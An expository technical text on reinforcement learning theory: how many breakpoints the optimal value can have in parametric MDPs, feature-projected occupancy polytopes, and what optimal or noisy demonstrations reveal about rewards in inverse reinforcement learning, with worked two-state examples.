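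Shortest-path problems are MDPs with deterministic transitions, in which the states are the points of a network, the actions are its links, and the reward is minus the length of a link. If the lengths change linearly with a parameter, the shortest path between two points of an n-point network can change n^Ω(log n) times, meaning at least n raised to some fixed multiple of log n. This grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The known upper bound, n^(log n + O(1)), has the same form. With n = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2018) proves that the lower bound holds even for networks that can be drawn without crossing links, which refuted an earlier conjecture.

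Shortest-path problems have no discounting, but the lower bound also holds for discounted MDPs. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* points out that these networks have no cycles and fit into layered networks of polynomial size, where each state can occur at only one step. Dividing the rewards at step h by γʰ then cancels the discounting. Giving the other states positive start probability cannot remove breakpoints, because the optimal value becomes a weighted sum of convex functions, which has a breakpoint wherever any of them does.

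Discounted MDPs can therefore have more than polynomially many breakpoints along a single line. For random transitions, this lower bound is still far below the upper bound of |A|^|S| − 1. The survey by Nemesch and colleagues does not cover MDPs, so it does not narrow the gap.

Along some lines, the optimal value has few pieces. Suppose the parameter changes the length of every marked link by the same amount and leaves the other links unchanged. The slope of a path's total length then depends only on how many marked links the path contains, which is a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Each slope can belong to only one piece of the optimal value, so there are at most n pieces. With discounting, the slope is a discounted count, which can take many more values, so this argument no longer works.

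### Rewards built from a few features

A common way to keep rewards manageable is to write them as weighted sums of k features:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_k φ_k(s, a)

The features φ are fixed and only the weights w vary. The scaled return of an occupancy measure d is then w · z, where

z_i = Σₛ,ₐ φ_i(s, a) d(s, a)

The vector z contains the policy's expected feature totals, scaled by 1−γ as returns are. The map from d to z is linear, so it projects the occupancy polytope to a polytope in k dimensions. Two policies with the same z have the same return under every reward in the family, so feature-based IRL cannot distinguish them by their returns.

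Every vertex of the projection comes from a deterministic policy, but Luo and Pappas note that not every deterministic policy gives a vertex. A deterministic policy's z may lie inside the projection or partway along one of its sides. It is then a weighted average of other achievable totals, which are also optimal whenever it is, so the policy can never be the unique optimum.

This explains the earlier finding about rewards that depend only on the state in the two-state example. The features indicate which state the process is in, so z gives the shares of time spent in states 1 and 2:

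| Policy | Share of time in (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|
| Stay in 1, go from 2 | (3/4, 1/4) |
| Stay in both | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Go from both | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Go from 1, stay in 2 | (1/4, 3/4) |

The kite collapses to a segment. The policies "stay in both" and "go from both" choose opposite actions in every state, but both map to the segment's midpoint. Neither is ever uniquely optimal, so the fan has two sectors instead of four, one for each state that could have the larger reward.

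The reduction can be large. *Lossless First-Action Menus* gives an example in which the first action leads at random to one of m states, where the decision maker chooses between a feature value of 0 and a feature value of 1. The states' probabilities are proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so all 2^m deterministic policies have different expected totals. But with one feature the projection is the segment from 0 to 1, so for m = 20 only two of the 1,048,576 policies can be uniquely optimal.

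This guarantee fails even with two features. A line of rewards r₀ + t·c is a weighted sum of the features r₀ and c with weights 1 and t, so the shortest-path examples produce polygons with more than polynomially many vertices. The number of vertices stays small under stronger conditions. If transitions are deterministic, there are H steps without discounting, and each step adds 1 to at most one of k features, then there are at most (H+1)^k possible feature totals, or 441 with 20 steps and two features.

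### Algorithms for several objectives

Research on multi-objective MDPs treats each feature as an objective and usually allows only positive weights, so the Pareto front corresponds to the part of the projected fan where all weights are positive. Recent algorithms explore the front by moving between neighbouring policies instead of trying one weight vector after another.

The method of Li and colleagues finds a first vertex by solving an ordinary MDP once, with any positive weights on the objectives. It then evaluates the |S|(|A|−1) policies that differ from the vertex's policy in a single state, discards those that another beats on every objective, and works out which faces of the front meet at the vertex. It repeats these steps for each new vertex on those faces until none remain. In tests with 5 and 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and 3 objectives, it found the entire front every time. The largest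 of these problems has 7⁸ = 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each vertex has only 48 neighbours to evaluate.

Li and colleagues also compare their method with optimistic linear support, which solves a new MDP for every vertex it finds. They argue that evaluating a policy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one. That favours their method in small problems, but with 100 states and 4 actions it would need 300 evaluations per vertex, and policy iteration often solves an MDP with far fewer. Reusing calculations could reduce the work, since neighbouring policies differ in only one state.

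Their result that neighbouring vertices differ in one state holds for almost all rewards, but it can fail for simple features. With state-only rewards in the two-state example, the two ends of the segment are neighbours, but their policies differ in both states. A search that changes the policy in one state at a time can still get from one end to the other through the midpoint, if it keeps policies that tie.

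Mifrani and Noll avoid this difficulty by searching the vertices of the occupancy polytope. They start from one efficient policy (one on the Pareto front), test each neighbour with a small linear program, and continue from those that pass. Their test problem is designing a two-component system, trading cost against reliability. The problem has two states and two decisions, and the components come up in random order. With 100 options per component there are 10⁸ deterministic policies, but an average of only 30.7 were efficient across 100 random instances. With 5 options the average was 12.5 out of 625. They report no running times.

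One of their instances has ten efficient deterministic policies, of which only four can be uniquely optimal. These four choose the same design whichever component comes first, while the other six choose different designs for the two orders. Since both orders are equally likely, each of the six has an expected cost and reliability score exactly halfway between those of two of the four.

For long-run averages, Luo and Pappas apply their theory to a sensor that must balance estimation errors against how often it transmits. Earlier work had shown that, for any fixed penalty per transmission, the best policy is to transmit once the time since the last successful update reaches a threshold. With |S| states, this leaves |S| + 1 candidate policies instead of 2^|S|, and Luo and Pappas can trace the front from one threshold to the next without solving any MDP. In their example, when 30% of transmissions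 get through, one policy is optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1. This is a single case study with two objectives, and the shortcut depends on the threshold structure.

*Lossless First-Action Menus* studies a problem that requires less than a complete list of policies. A planner must reserve some first actions before learning the weights but can choose all later actions afterwards. The preprint proves that a menu of first actions loses nothing, whatever the weights, if and only if its continuations reach every vertex of the projected polytope. One action may be enough even if there are exponentially many vertices, because its continuations can reach them all.

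Checking a menu only at extreme weights can miss gaps. Suppose the possible totals are (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), and the menu contains only the first two. One of these is optimal at all four combinations of weights ±1, but with weights (1, 0) the missing total scores 1 and the others score 0. The preprint's algorithm avoids such gaps by first finding all v vertices, and it computes a smallest menu in time 2^O(v) times a polynomial in the size of the input. The preprint reports no experiments, and the exponential factor makes the guarantee useful only when there are few vertices.

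When there are too many vertices to list, a decision maker may settle for nearly optimal policies. For problems with one parameter and nonnegative costs, Nemesch and colleagues describe a variant of the Eisner-Severance method that guarantees a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the best at every parameter value. Given a fast solver, the method needs only polynomially many solutions in the input size and 1/ε, even if the number of breakpoints in the exact solution is not polynomial.

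## What does an optimal demonstrator's behaviour reveal about the reward?

In the simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner knows the transition probabilities, the start distribution, the discount factor and what the demonstrator does in every state it visits. The demonstrator's policy exactly maximises expected return. Many rewards still fit the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with pointing out in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

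Write d_E for the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A reward r fits the behaviour if no policy does better under it, so that

r · d_E = J*(r)

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define the feasible reward set as all rewards that pass this test, and they trace the idea to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues. They assume a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. In a discounted MDP with no bounds on the reward, the feasible reward set is exactly the normal cone at d_E.

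The feasible reward set is never empty because it always contains the zero reward, so no behaviour in a single known environment can contradict the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator acts out of habit instead, the learner can't tell from the set that the assumption is wrong.

### Ng and Russell's condition

The first description of the feasible set predates the term. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, for rewards that depend only on the current state. Write R for the column of |S| state rewards, P_π for the matrix whose row s lists the next-state probabilities under the demonstrator's action in s, and P_a for the matrix of next-state probabilities when the decision maker takes action a in every state. The policy π is optimal from every state exactly when

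(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality holds entry by entry.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the discounted expected number of visits to s′ when the demonstrator starts in s. Multiplying it by R gives the demonstrator's value function V. The factor P_π − P_a is the difference in next-state probabilities between following the demonstrator and taking action a. The condition therefore requires the demonstrator's choice to lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those action a leads to.

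The immediate reward does not appear in the comparison because it is the same for all actions in a state. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition this way, by cancelling R(s) from the Bellman optimality condition. What remains is the advantage with its sign reversed and divided by γ:

Adv(s, a) = γ [(P_a V)(s) − (P_π V)(s)]

Ng and Russell's inequalities hold exactly when no action has a positive advantage. When every state has positive start probability, this is also the condition for a reward to lie in the normal cone. The rewards that satisfy the inequalities are then the part of the normal cone that lies in the |S|-dimensional space of state-only rewards.

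In the two-state example, let the reward be p in state 1 and q in state 2, whatever the action. For the policy "stay in 1, go from 2", both rows of P_π are (1, 0), and the inverse matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The values are V = (2p, p + q). The two nontrivial inequalities, one for going from state 1 and one for staying in state 2, both reduce to p ≥ q. The demonstrator goes to state 1 and stays there, so state 1 must be at least as rewarding as state 2.

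For "stay in both", the values are (2p, 2q). The inequality for state 1 gives p ≥ q and the one for state 2 gives q ≥ p, so only constant rewards satisfy both. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward is (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives 1 for staying in either state and 0 for going. A learner who considers only state rewards will conclude that the demonstrator is indifferent between all policies. Planning with a constant reward might then produce "go from both", whose true return is 0, whereas the demonstrator's is 1. The learner has no sign of the error, because constant rewards satisfy the optimality condition for every policy.

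### What the cone leaves open

The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine the reward's scale or its shaping part, since neither affects which policies are optimal. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes most of the shaping. In the example, a shaping vector is the same for both actions only when η is constant, so this requirement reduces the shaping from two dimensions to one.

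The demonstrator's behaviour also does not determine where the reward lies within the cone. If the demonstrator stays in state 1 and goes from state 2, the learner knows that u ≥ 0 and v ≤ u/2. With u = 1, the behaviour is the same whether v is 0.4, which makes staying in state 2 mildly rewarding, or −1,000, which makes it disastrous.

The zero reward is always a possible solution. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives it as the simplest example of one that carries no useful information about the task.

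Some conclusions hold for every reward in the cone, and these are what the learner really knows. Watching the demonstrator establishes that d_E does at least as well as each alternative d′, so r · (d_E − d′) ≥ 0. A comparison between two other policies follows only if it is a positive combination of these inequalities. Suppose the demonstrator stays in both states. Then

- beating "go from 1, stay in 2" means u/2 − v/4 ≥ 0, and
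- beating "stay in 1, go from 2" means v/2 − u/4 ≥ 0.

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 3u/4 ≥ 0, so "stay in 1, go from 2" is at least as good as "go from both", although the demonstrator followed neither. But no combination of the inequalities ranks "stay in 1, go from 2" against "go from 1, stay in 2", because the cone contains rewards with u > v and rewards with v > u.

### How many bits does one policy carry?

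There are at most |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so learning which one the demonstrator follows gives at most log₂(|A|^|S|) = |S| log₂|A| bits of information. With 50 states and 4 actions, the limit is 100 bits. After shaping is removed, the reward still has |S|(|A|−1) = 150 unknown numbers, so the policy provides less than one bit per unknown on average. Once the learner has seen the action in every state, watching the same policy again adds no information.

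The actual amount depends on how likely each policy was beforehand. If a policy had probability p, observing it gives log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose that every direction of (u, v) in the plane of the two-state example is equally likely. The probability of each policy is then the width of its sector divided by 360 degrees:

| Observed policy | Probability | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1, go from 2 | 32.4% | 1.63 |
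| Go from 1, stay in 2 | 32.4% | 1.63 |
| Go from both | 25.0% | 2.00 |
| Stay in both | 10.2% | 3.29 |

The probability-weighted average is about 1.89 bits, slightly below the limit of 2. The learner gains the most information from observing the policy with the narrowest sector. Specifying the direction to the nearest degree would take log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits, so the observation supplies less than a quarter of that on average.

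The figure of 1.89 bits assumes that the reward's direction is uniform in this particular plane. If the four entries of the reward are instead independent draws from a standard normal distribution, "stay in both" has probability 13.4%, "go from both" has 29.6% and the other two have 28.5% each. The average then rises to 1.94 bits. The limit of 2 bits holds for any distribution over rewards.

### States the demonstrator never visits

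A real demonstrator may visit only a small part of the environment. Suppose every run of the two-state example starts in state 1 and the demonstrator stays there. The learner never sees what the demonstrator would do in state 2. The feasible reward set is the merged sector found earlier, u ≥ 0 and v ≤ 2u, which combines the cones of "stay in both" and "stay in 1, go from 2". It covers 42.6% of the directions, so the observation gives 1.23 bits. Averaged over the three behaviours observable from state 1, the information is 1.55 bits, down from 1.89.

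The behaviour in state 1 still limits the reward in state 2. If the reward for staying in state 2 were more than twice the reward for staying in state 1, the demonstrator would have left. According to Skalse and colleagues, the general pattern is that rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but the rewards for actions leading into those states may have to be low enough to offset the rewards available there, so that leaving the demonstrated path is not attractive. For example, v could be 10 if moving there from state 1 had a large enough penalty to make the move not worthwhile.

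Lazzati and colleagues note that earlier definitions of the feasible set assumed that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. Ng and Russell's condition also requires an action for every state. A learner who guesses the actions in unvisited states can rule out the true reward. For example, if the true reward has u = v = 1 and the learner guesses that the demonstrator would go from state 2, the condition becomes v ≤ u/2, which the true reward violates. Using d_E avoids this problem because d_E depends only on what the demonstrator does in visited states.

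The information the learner gains about the reward is, on average, at most log₂|A| bits times the expected number of distinct states in which it sees an action. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, a demonstrator who always takes a shortest path from one corner to the opposite one visits 19 of the 100 cells, so the learner gains at most 38 bits, compared with a limit of 200 if it saw an action in every cell.

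If the demonstrator is deterministic, a finite number of runs can be enough to collect all of this. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a sufficient number of runs for seeing every state that the demonstrator can visit, with probability at least 1 − δ:

N ≥ log(number of such states / δ) / p_min

Here p_min is the probability that a single run reaches the least likely of these states, and each run must have at least |S| steps. With 20 such states, a p_min of 5% and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 120 runs. Further runs would show only actions the learner has already seen.

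### Knowing every optimal action

A demonstrator who is indifferent between two actions may always choose the same one. The learner then sees one optimal action and can't tell whether the other is worse or equally good. Skalse and colleagues study a demonstrator who takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action the learner never sees in a visited state must be strictly worse.

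They prove that knowing every optimal action in every state determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, the changes to the reward described earlier that leave the set of optimal actions the same in every state.

In the geometry, the complete list of optimal actions identifies one of the nine cones in the two-state example and also says that the reward is in its relative interior. A single observed policy gives only one of the four sectors, with its boundary rays and the origin included. Compare what the learner can conclude about a demonstrator who always stays in state 1:

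| What the learner knows | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator stays in state 2 | u/2 ≤ v ≤ 2u |
| Staying is the only optimal action in both states | u/2 < v < 2u |
| Both actions are optimal in state 2, and only staying is optimal in state 1 | v = u/2, with u > 0 |

The second row differs from the first only by the boundary, which has zero volume, but it excludes the zero reward, so the learner knows that the demonstrator has some preference. The third row is far more informative because indifference in state 2 fixes the ratio of v to u, leaving only scale and shaping unknown. In general, when every state has positive start probability, each extra optimal action lowers the dimension of the set of remaining possible rewards by one.

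Such ties are common in hand-written rewards, but a learner can use one only if it is confident that the demonstrator would have revealed the tie. If the demonstrator always stays when indifferent, the learner sees "stay in both" and wrongly concludes from the second row that v > u/2.

Skalse and colleagues say that their theorem also describes the reward ambiguity of algorithms such as Ng and Russell's, which observe an optimal policy. That is correct only if the policy gives every optimal action positive probability. Ng and Russell's inequalities are non-strict, so the zero reward satisfies them, but an optimality-preserving transformation can't produce the zero reward from one that makes some action strictly worse than optimal.

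Whether the learner knows every optimal action or only one optimal policy matters when it wants to plan. Skalse and colleagues call a data source sufficient for a task if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in the task. The complete list of optimal actions is sufficient for computing the set of optimal policies in the same environment, but one optimal policy is not. The rewards for which that policy is optimal form a cone, and those on the boundary have other optimal policies as well.

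### Choosing one reward from the set

In a small MDP, a learner could report the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward. Lazzati and colleagues cite an algorithm for unknown environments whose sample requirement grows at most quadratically with the number of states. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the set efficiently when the state space is very large, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Many applications also need a single reward to plan with, and choosing one requires an assumption that the demonstrations don't supply.

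Ng and Russell choose the reward that separates the demonstrator's policy most clearly from the alternatives. One version uses a linear program to maximise the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over all states. The reward must be bounded, because scaling it up would otherwise increase the gaps without limit. A penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards favours rewards that are zero in most states.

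Apply this to "stay in 1, go from 2", with u and v between −1 and 1. The gaps are 3u/2 in state 1 and u/2 − v in state 2, so with a penalty of weight λ the objective is

2u − v − λ(|u| + |v|)

If λ is below 1, the answer is u = 1 and v = −1. If λ is between 1 and 2, it is u = 1 and v = 0, which rewards only staying in state 1. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the answer is the zero reward. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, so λ alone determines whether we infer that the demonstrator dislikes state 2 or doesn't care about it.

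**Feature matching.** Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, without trying to recover the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's return is w · z, where w is the vector of weights and z is the policy's vector of expected feature totals. If a policy's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, its return is within ε of the demonstrator's for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know which of these vectors is the true one.

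Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, beginning with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every listed policy by the largest margin, solves the MDP for those weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the listed policies then has totals within ε of the demonstrator's, where a mixture draws one policy at random at the start of each run.

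In the two-state example, let the features be the shares of time spent on "1 stay" and "2 stay", and let the demonstrator follow "stay in 1, go from 2", with totals (3/4, 0). The first weights depend on the policy that starts the list:

| First policy on the list | Its totals | First weights (up to scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Go from both | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Go from 1, stay in 2 | (0, 3/4) | (1, −1) |
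| Stay in both | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, −2) |

All three sets of weights lead to the demonstrator's policy in the next step, so the algorithm finds the right behaviour from three different rewards. Intermediate weights can fall outside the feasible set. For example, if the demonstrator stays in both states and the list starts with "stay in 1, go from 2", the first weights are proportional to (−1, 2), for which "go from 1, stay in 2" is optimal. The second round gives (1, 1), which leads to the demonstrator's policy.

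The main assumption is that the features capture what the demonstrator cares about. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128 × 128 grid with one feature for each of 64 square blocks of cells, so 64 weights replaced 16,384 state rewards. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in any state. Omitting a very important feature would therefore make the guarantee useless.

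Ramachandran and Amir compute a posterior distribution over rewards by combining the demonstrations with a prior distribution, which expresses what the learner believed beforehand. Their model allows for noisy choices, but if the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the prior is continuous, the posterior is the prior restricted to the cone and rescaled. The demonstrations therefore don't change the relative odds of rewards inside the cone. For example, if the learner initially considered v = 0 twice as likely as v = −1, with u = 1 in both cases, that ratio stays the same.

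To act on the posterior, one can choose the policy with the smallest average regret. Lazzati and Metelli show that this is the same as planning with the average reward. The optimal return in the definition of regret does not depend on the policy chosen, so minimising average regret means maximising average return. Return is linear in the reward, so averaging r · d over all rewards gives the average reward times d. With u and v independently uniform between −1 and 1, the posterior mean after observing "stay in 1, go from 2" is u = 8/15 and v = −11/30, or about (0.53, −0.37).

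A uniform prior over this square of rewards favours some policies over others. "Stay in both" has a prior probability of 12.5%, "go from both" has 25% and the other two have 31.25% each. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior over a cube of rewards can also favour some deterministic policies.

**Centroid.** Lazzati and Metelli's alternative is to bound the optimal policy's values and advantages instead of the rewards. They adjust the bound on the values so that the resulting box has the same volume in reward space for every deterministic policy.

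The average reward over such a box is easy to find. The values range symmetrically around zero, so they average to zero, and the advantages of unused actions range from some −C to 0, so they average to −C/2. The average reward is therefore 0 for every demonstrated action and −C/2 for every other action. After adding a constant and rescaling, we get the centroid:

- 1 for the demonstrated action in a visited state
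- 0 for any other action in a visited state
- 1/|A| for every action in an unvisited state

The value 1/|A| arises because each action in an unvisited state is the optimal one in an equal share of the region.

For "stay in 1, go from 2", the centroid is (1, 0, 0, 1), which converts to u = 2/3 and v = −2/3. The margin rule without a penalty gives the same answer up to scale. If the learner sees only a demonstrator who starts in state 1 and stays, the centroid is (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2), which converts to u = 5/6 and v = 1/6. Under this reward the best action in state 2 is to go, although the learner has never seen the demonstrator there.

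Giving every policy equal volume is itself a prior belief, and the region depends on the environment. If the reward describes what a person wants, it is odd that changing the discount factor changes which rewards are plausible. Lazzati and Metelli treat the prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that real rewards follow it. They also note that a region balanced for one environment may be unbalanced in another.

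The margin and centroid rules also infer a preference from every choice. In four cells of the earlier 3 × 3 grid, moving up and moving right were equally good, but a demonstrator might always move right first. The centroid then assigns a reward of 1 to moving right and 0 to moving up. The true reward has a tie, so it lies on the boundary of the demonstrator's cone, and a rule that always selects a reward from the interior cannot recover it.

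### Reproducing the demonstrator in the same environment

If the learned reward lies in the interior of the demonstrator's cone, d_E is its only optimal occupancy measure. Planning with this reward in the same environment therefore reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in every state the demonstrator visits. Since the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward, the resulting policy has zero regret under the true reward, however far the learned reward is from the true one.

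Under the centroid reward, the demonstrator collects 1 at every step, the largest reward available. Any policy with a different occupancy measure must sometimes use another state-action pair, where the reward is only 0 or 1/|A|, so it collects less. This argument doesn't use the transition probabilities. *Offline Inverse RL* similarly argues that, when learning from recorded data, seeing the expert's actions should always be enough to produce at least one reward that makes the expert optimal, whichever policy collected the rest of the data.

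A reward on the boundary fits the demonstrations equally well but also makes other policies optimal. Suppose the true reward has u = 1 and v = −1, and the demonstrator stays in state 1 and goes from state 2, for a return of 3/4. The learned reward (1, 1/2) passes Ng and Russell's test when the test covers state-action rewards. But "stay in both" is also optimal for this reward, and a planner that chooses it gets a true return of 0. The planner can do even worse with the zero reward, which allows it to choose "go from 1, stay in 2", with a true return of −3/4.

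Adding a small positive multiple of the centroid to a boundary reward moves it into the interior and removes the tie. For example, adding a tenth of (2/3, −2/3) to (1, 1/2) gives about (1.07, 0.43), which is below the line v = u/2. If the reward is still very close to the boundary, a rounding error in the learned reward or in the planner may be enough to cross it. The centroid itself is far from the boundary when the learner has seen every state, because each unused action then has an advantage of exactly −1. By the earlier bound, the policy remains optimal if each entry of the reward changes by at most (1−γ)/2, which is 1/4 in the two-state example.

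Matching the demonstrator is a weak test of whether the learned reward is true. A learner who only wants to act like the demonstrator in the same environment could copy the actions in visited states without learning a reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) separates this use of IRL from its use for understanding what someone wants. The demonstrations fit both v = 0 and v = −1,000. The choice between these values doesn't matter for imitation, but it greatly changes the estimate of how much the demonstrator would give up to avoid being held in state 2.

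## What happens when the demonstrations are noisy or imperfect?

Inferring the reward from the normal cone assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Even one mistake can leave the cone at the resulting occupancy measure with zero volume and exclude the true reward from it. The usual remedy is to accept every reward under which the demonstrator's regret is small. This larger set can include the true reward, but defining it requires specifying how small the regret is and on what scale to measure it.

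### How a rare slip collapses the cone

Let the true reward in the two-state example have u = 1 and v = 0, so that the optimal policy is "stay in 1, go from 2". Suppose the demonstrator follows this policy but stays in state 2 on 1% of visits. The occupancy measure is then about

d = (0.7487, 0, 0.0025, 0.2487)

This point lies on the edge between "stay in 1, go from 2" and "stay in both", very close to the vertex for the first policy. Without the slip, the feasible reward set would be the sector u ≥ 0, v ≤ u/2. With the slip, both actions in state 2 must be optimal, which leaves only the ray v = u/2 with u ≥ 0. The learner therefore infers that the reward for staying in state 2 is exactly half the reward for staying in state 1, when it is actually zero.

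The size of the slip doesn't matter, because the cone depends only on which entries of d are zero. If the demonstrator occasionally takes each action in every state, the cone contains only rewards under which all policies tie. A log that sometimes records the wrong action has the same effect as a real mistake.

More data makes a learner that requires exact optimality more likely to rule out the true reward, because the learner is more likely to have seen a slip. With a 1% slip rate, the chance that it has seen at least one is 18% after 20 visits to state 2, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500.

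### Accepting a small regret

The slackened feasible set contains every reward r for which

J*(r) − r · d ≤ ε

This moves each inequality that defines the cone outwards by ε. With u = 1, the demonstrator's regret is about 0.0025 × (1/2 − v) when v is at most 1/2, and about 0.497 × (v − 1/2) when v is between 1/2 and 2. Different values of ε accept these ranges:

| ε | Accepted values of v when u = 1 |
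|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.001 | 0.10 to 0.502 |
| 0.002 | −0.30 to 0.504 |
| 0.01 | −3.5 to 0.52 |
| 0.1 | −39 to 0.70 |

The demonstrator's true regret is about 0.00126, so any smaller ε excludes the true value v = 0. The ranges are lopsided because the demonstrator spends only 0.25% of the time on "2 stay", so a low v produces little regret. If v is above 1/2, the demonstrator should almost always stay in state 2 but almost never does, and regret rises about 200 times as fast.

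A demonstrator's mistakes can even be informative. Flawless demonstrations put no lower bound on v, but if a demonstrator stays in state 2 on 1% of visits and still loses at most 0.002, v cannot be very low.

But planning with an accepted reward can still produce a worse policy than the demonstrator's. The reward v = 0.504 passes the test at ε = 0.002, although it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Planning with it produces "stay in both", whose true return is 0.5, while the imperfect demonstrator gets 0.749. Lazzati and colleagues give a sufficient condition for avoiding such losses, namely that every policy that is nearly optimal for the learned reward has an occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. The condition fails here because the occupancy measure of "stay in both" is far from the demonstrator's.

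### Regret depends on the scale of the reward

Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every regret by ten without changing which policies are best. If the scale is not fixed, a slackened set therefore excludes no preferences, because any reward belongs to the set once it is scaled down enough. Fixing u = 1 solves this in the example, but it assumes that the demonstrator likes staying in state 1.

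Kim and colleagues instead require rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. The constant reward meets this requirement, and mixing another reward half and half with it halves every regret without changing how policies are ranked. For example, the rewards (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4) both sum to 1, and both correspond to points with v = −u and u > 0. The regret of the demonstrator with the 1% slip is about 0.0013 under the first and 0.0009 under the second, so with ε = 0.001 only the second is accepted. For any positive ε, a reward that gives any chosen ranking of policies will be accepted once it is mixed with enough of the constant reward. The constraint therefore limits only how strongly an accepted reward can favor some policies over others.

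Dividing the demonstrator's return by the optimal return gives a measure that doesn't depend on the reward's scale. Lazzati and colleagues consider this ratio for nonnegative rewards, but keep the difference between the two returns as their main measure because it is more common and easier to analyse. Adding a constant to the reward changes the ratio. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), the demonstrator achieves 99.83% of the optimal return, and adding 1 to every entry raises this to 99.93%.

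Known differences in performance can set the scale of the reward properly. Kim and colleagues show how to add constraints requiring one demonstrator to outperform another by at least a given margin. Margins add up along a chain, so if A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.2, the returns of the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3. This rules out the constant reward and heavily diluted rewards, but someone has to measure the margins.

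### How much data does the feasible set require?

A learner who has to estimate the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy from samples can only approximate the feasible set of rewards. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. An algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, this distance is at most a chosen tolerance. When it is, some reward in the estimated set is close to the true one, but the learner still doesn't know which.

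*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses the same distance and extends the problem to imperfect demonstrators. According to Lazzati and colleagues, the quadratic limit on samples described in the previous section applies to the algorithms in both papers, and both papers' lower bounds also grow with the number of states.

Lazzati and colleagues use a simple problem to prove that known features don't remove this dependence on the number of states. The problem has S states, and each run lasts one step. In every state, action a gives the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, and action b gives 0. If the demonstrator picks a in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if the demonstrator picks b in just one state and a in the rest, θ must be 0. The Hausdorff distance between these two feasible sets is 1, so a learner has to check the demonstrator's action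 in all S states to tell which set is right.

The example is another case of the collapse, and slack largely prevents it. With 1,000 equally likely states and an allowed regret of 0.01, the set is −0.01 ≤ θ ≤ 1 if the demonstrator always picks a. With one deviation, only the lower end changes, to about −0.01001. Lazzati and colleagues use the same example to prove that learning the slackened set also requires at least S observations, but their definition requires the algorithm to reach any specified accuracy. If an error of 0.001 is acceptable, the two slackened sets are practically the same, and the example no longer shows that the learner must visit every state.

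Learning from recorded data is harder still, because the learner can't try actions that the data do not contain. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give algorithms for this setting that need a polynomial number of samples, close to their lower bounds. They also use a stricter notion of distance between rewards. As Lazzati and colleagues describe it, two rewards are close only if every policy has nearly the same return under both.

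No algorithm can always find a single reward that is close to the true one in this sense, even if it knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy exactly. Lazzati and colleagues prove this by considering a policy that visits none of the states the demonstrator visits. The demonstrations are consistent with both a very low and a very high return for that policy.

### Scoring rewards by degree of consistency

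The feasible set treats every reward outside it as equally wrong. Lazzati and colleagues object to this with the example of a demonstrator who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward gives 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, and another gives 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake. The muffin is nearly optimal under the first reward but far from optimal under the second. Their reward compatibility framework scores each reward by the demonstrator's regret under it, which is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. If the demonstrator's regret should lie in a known range, the score is instead the distance from that range.

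This changes what the algorithm has to produce. Instead of describing an infinite set, it takes one proposed reward and a threshold and answers whether the score is below the threshold. It needs two estimates:

- the demonstrator's return under the proposed reward, which is the average over the recorded runs
- the best achievable return, which the learner finds by exploring the environment and then planning

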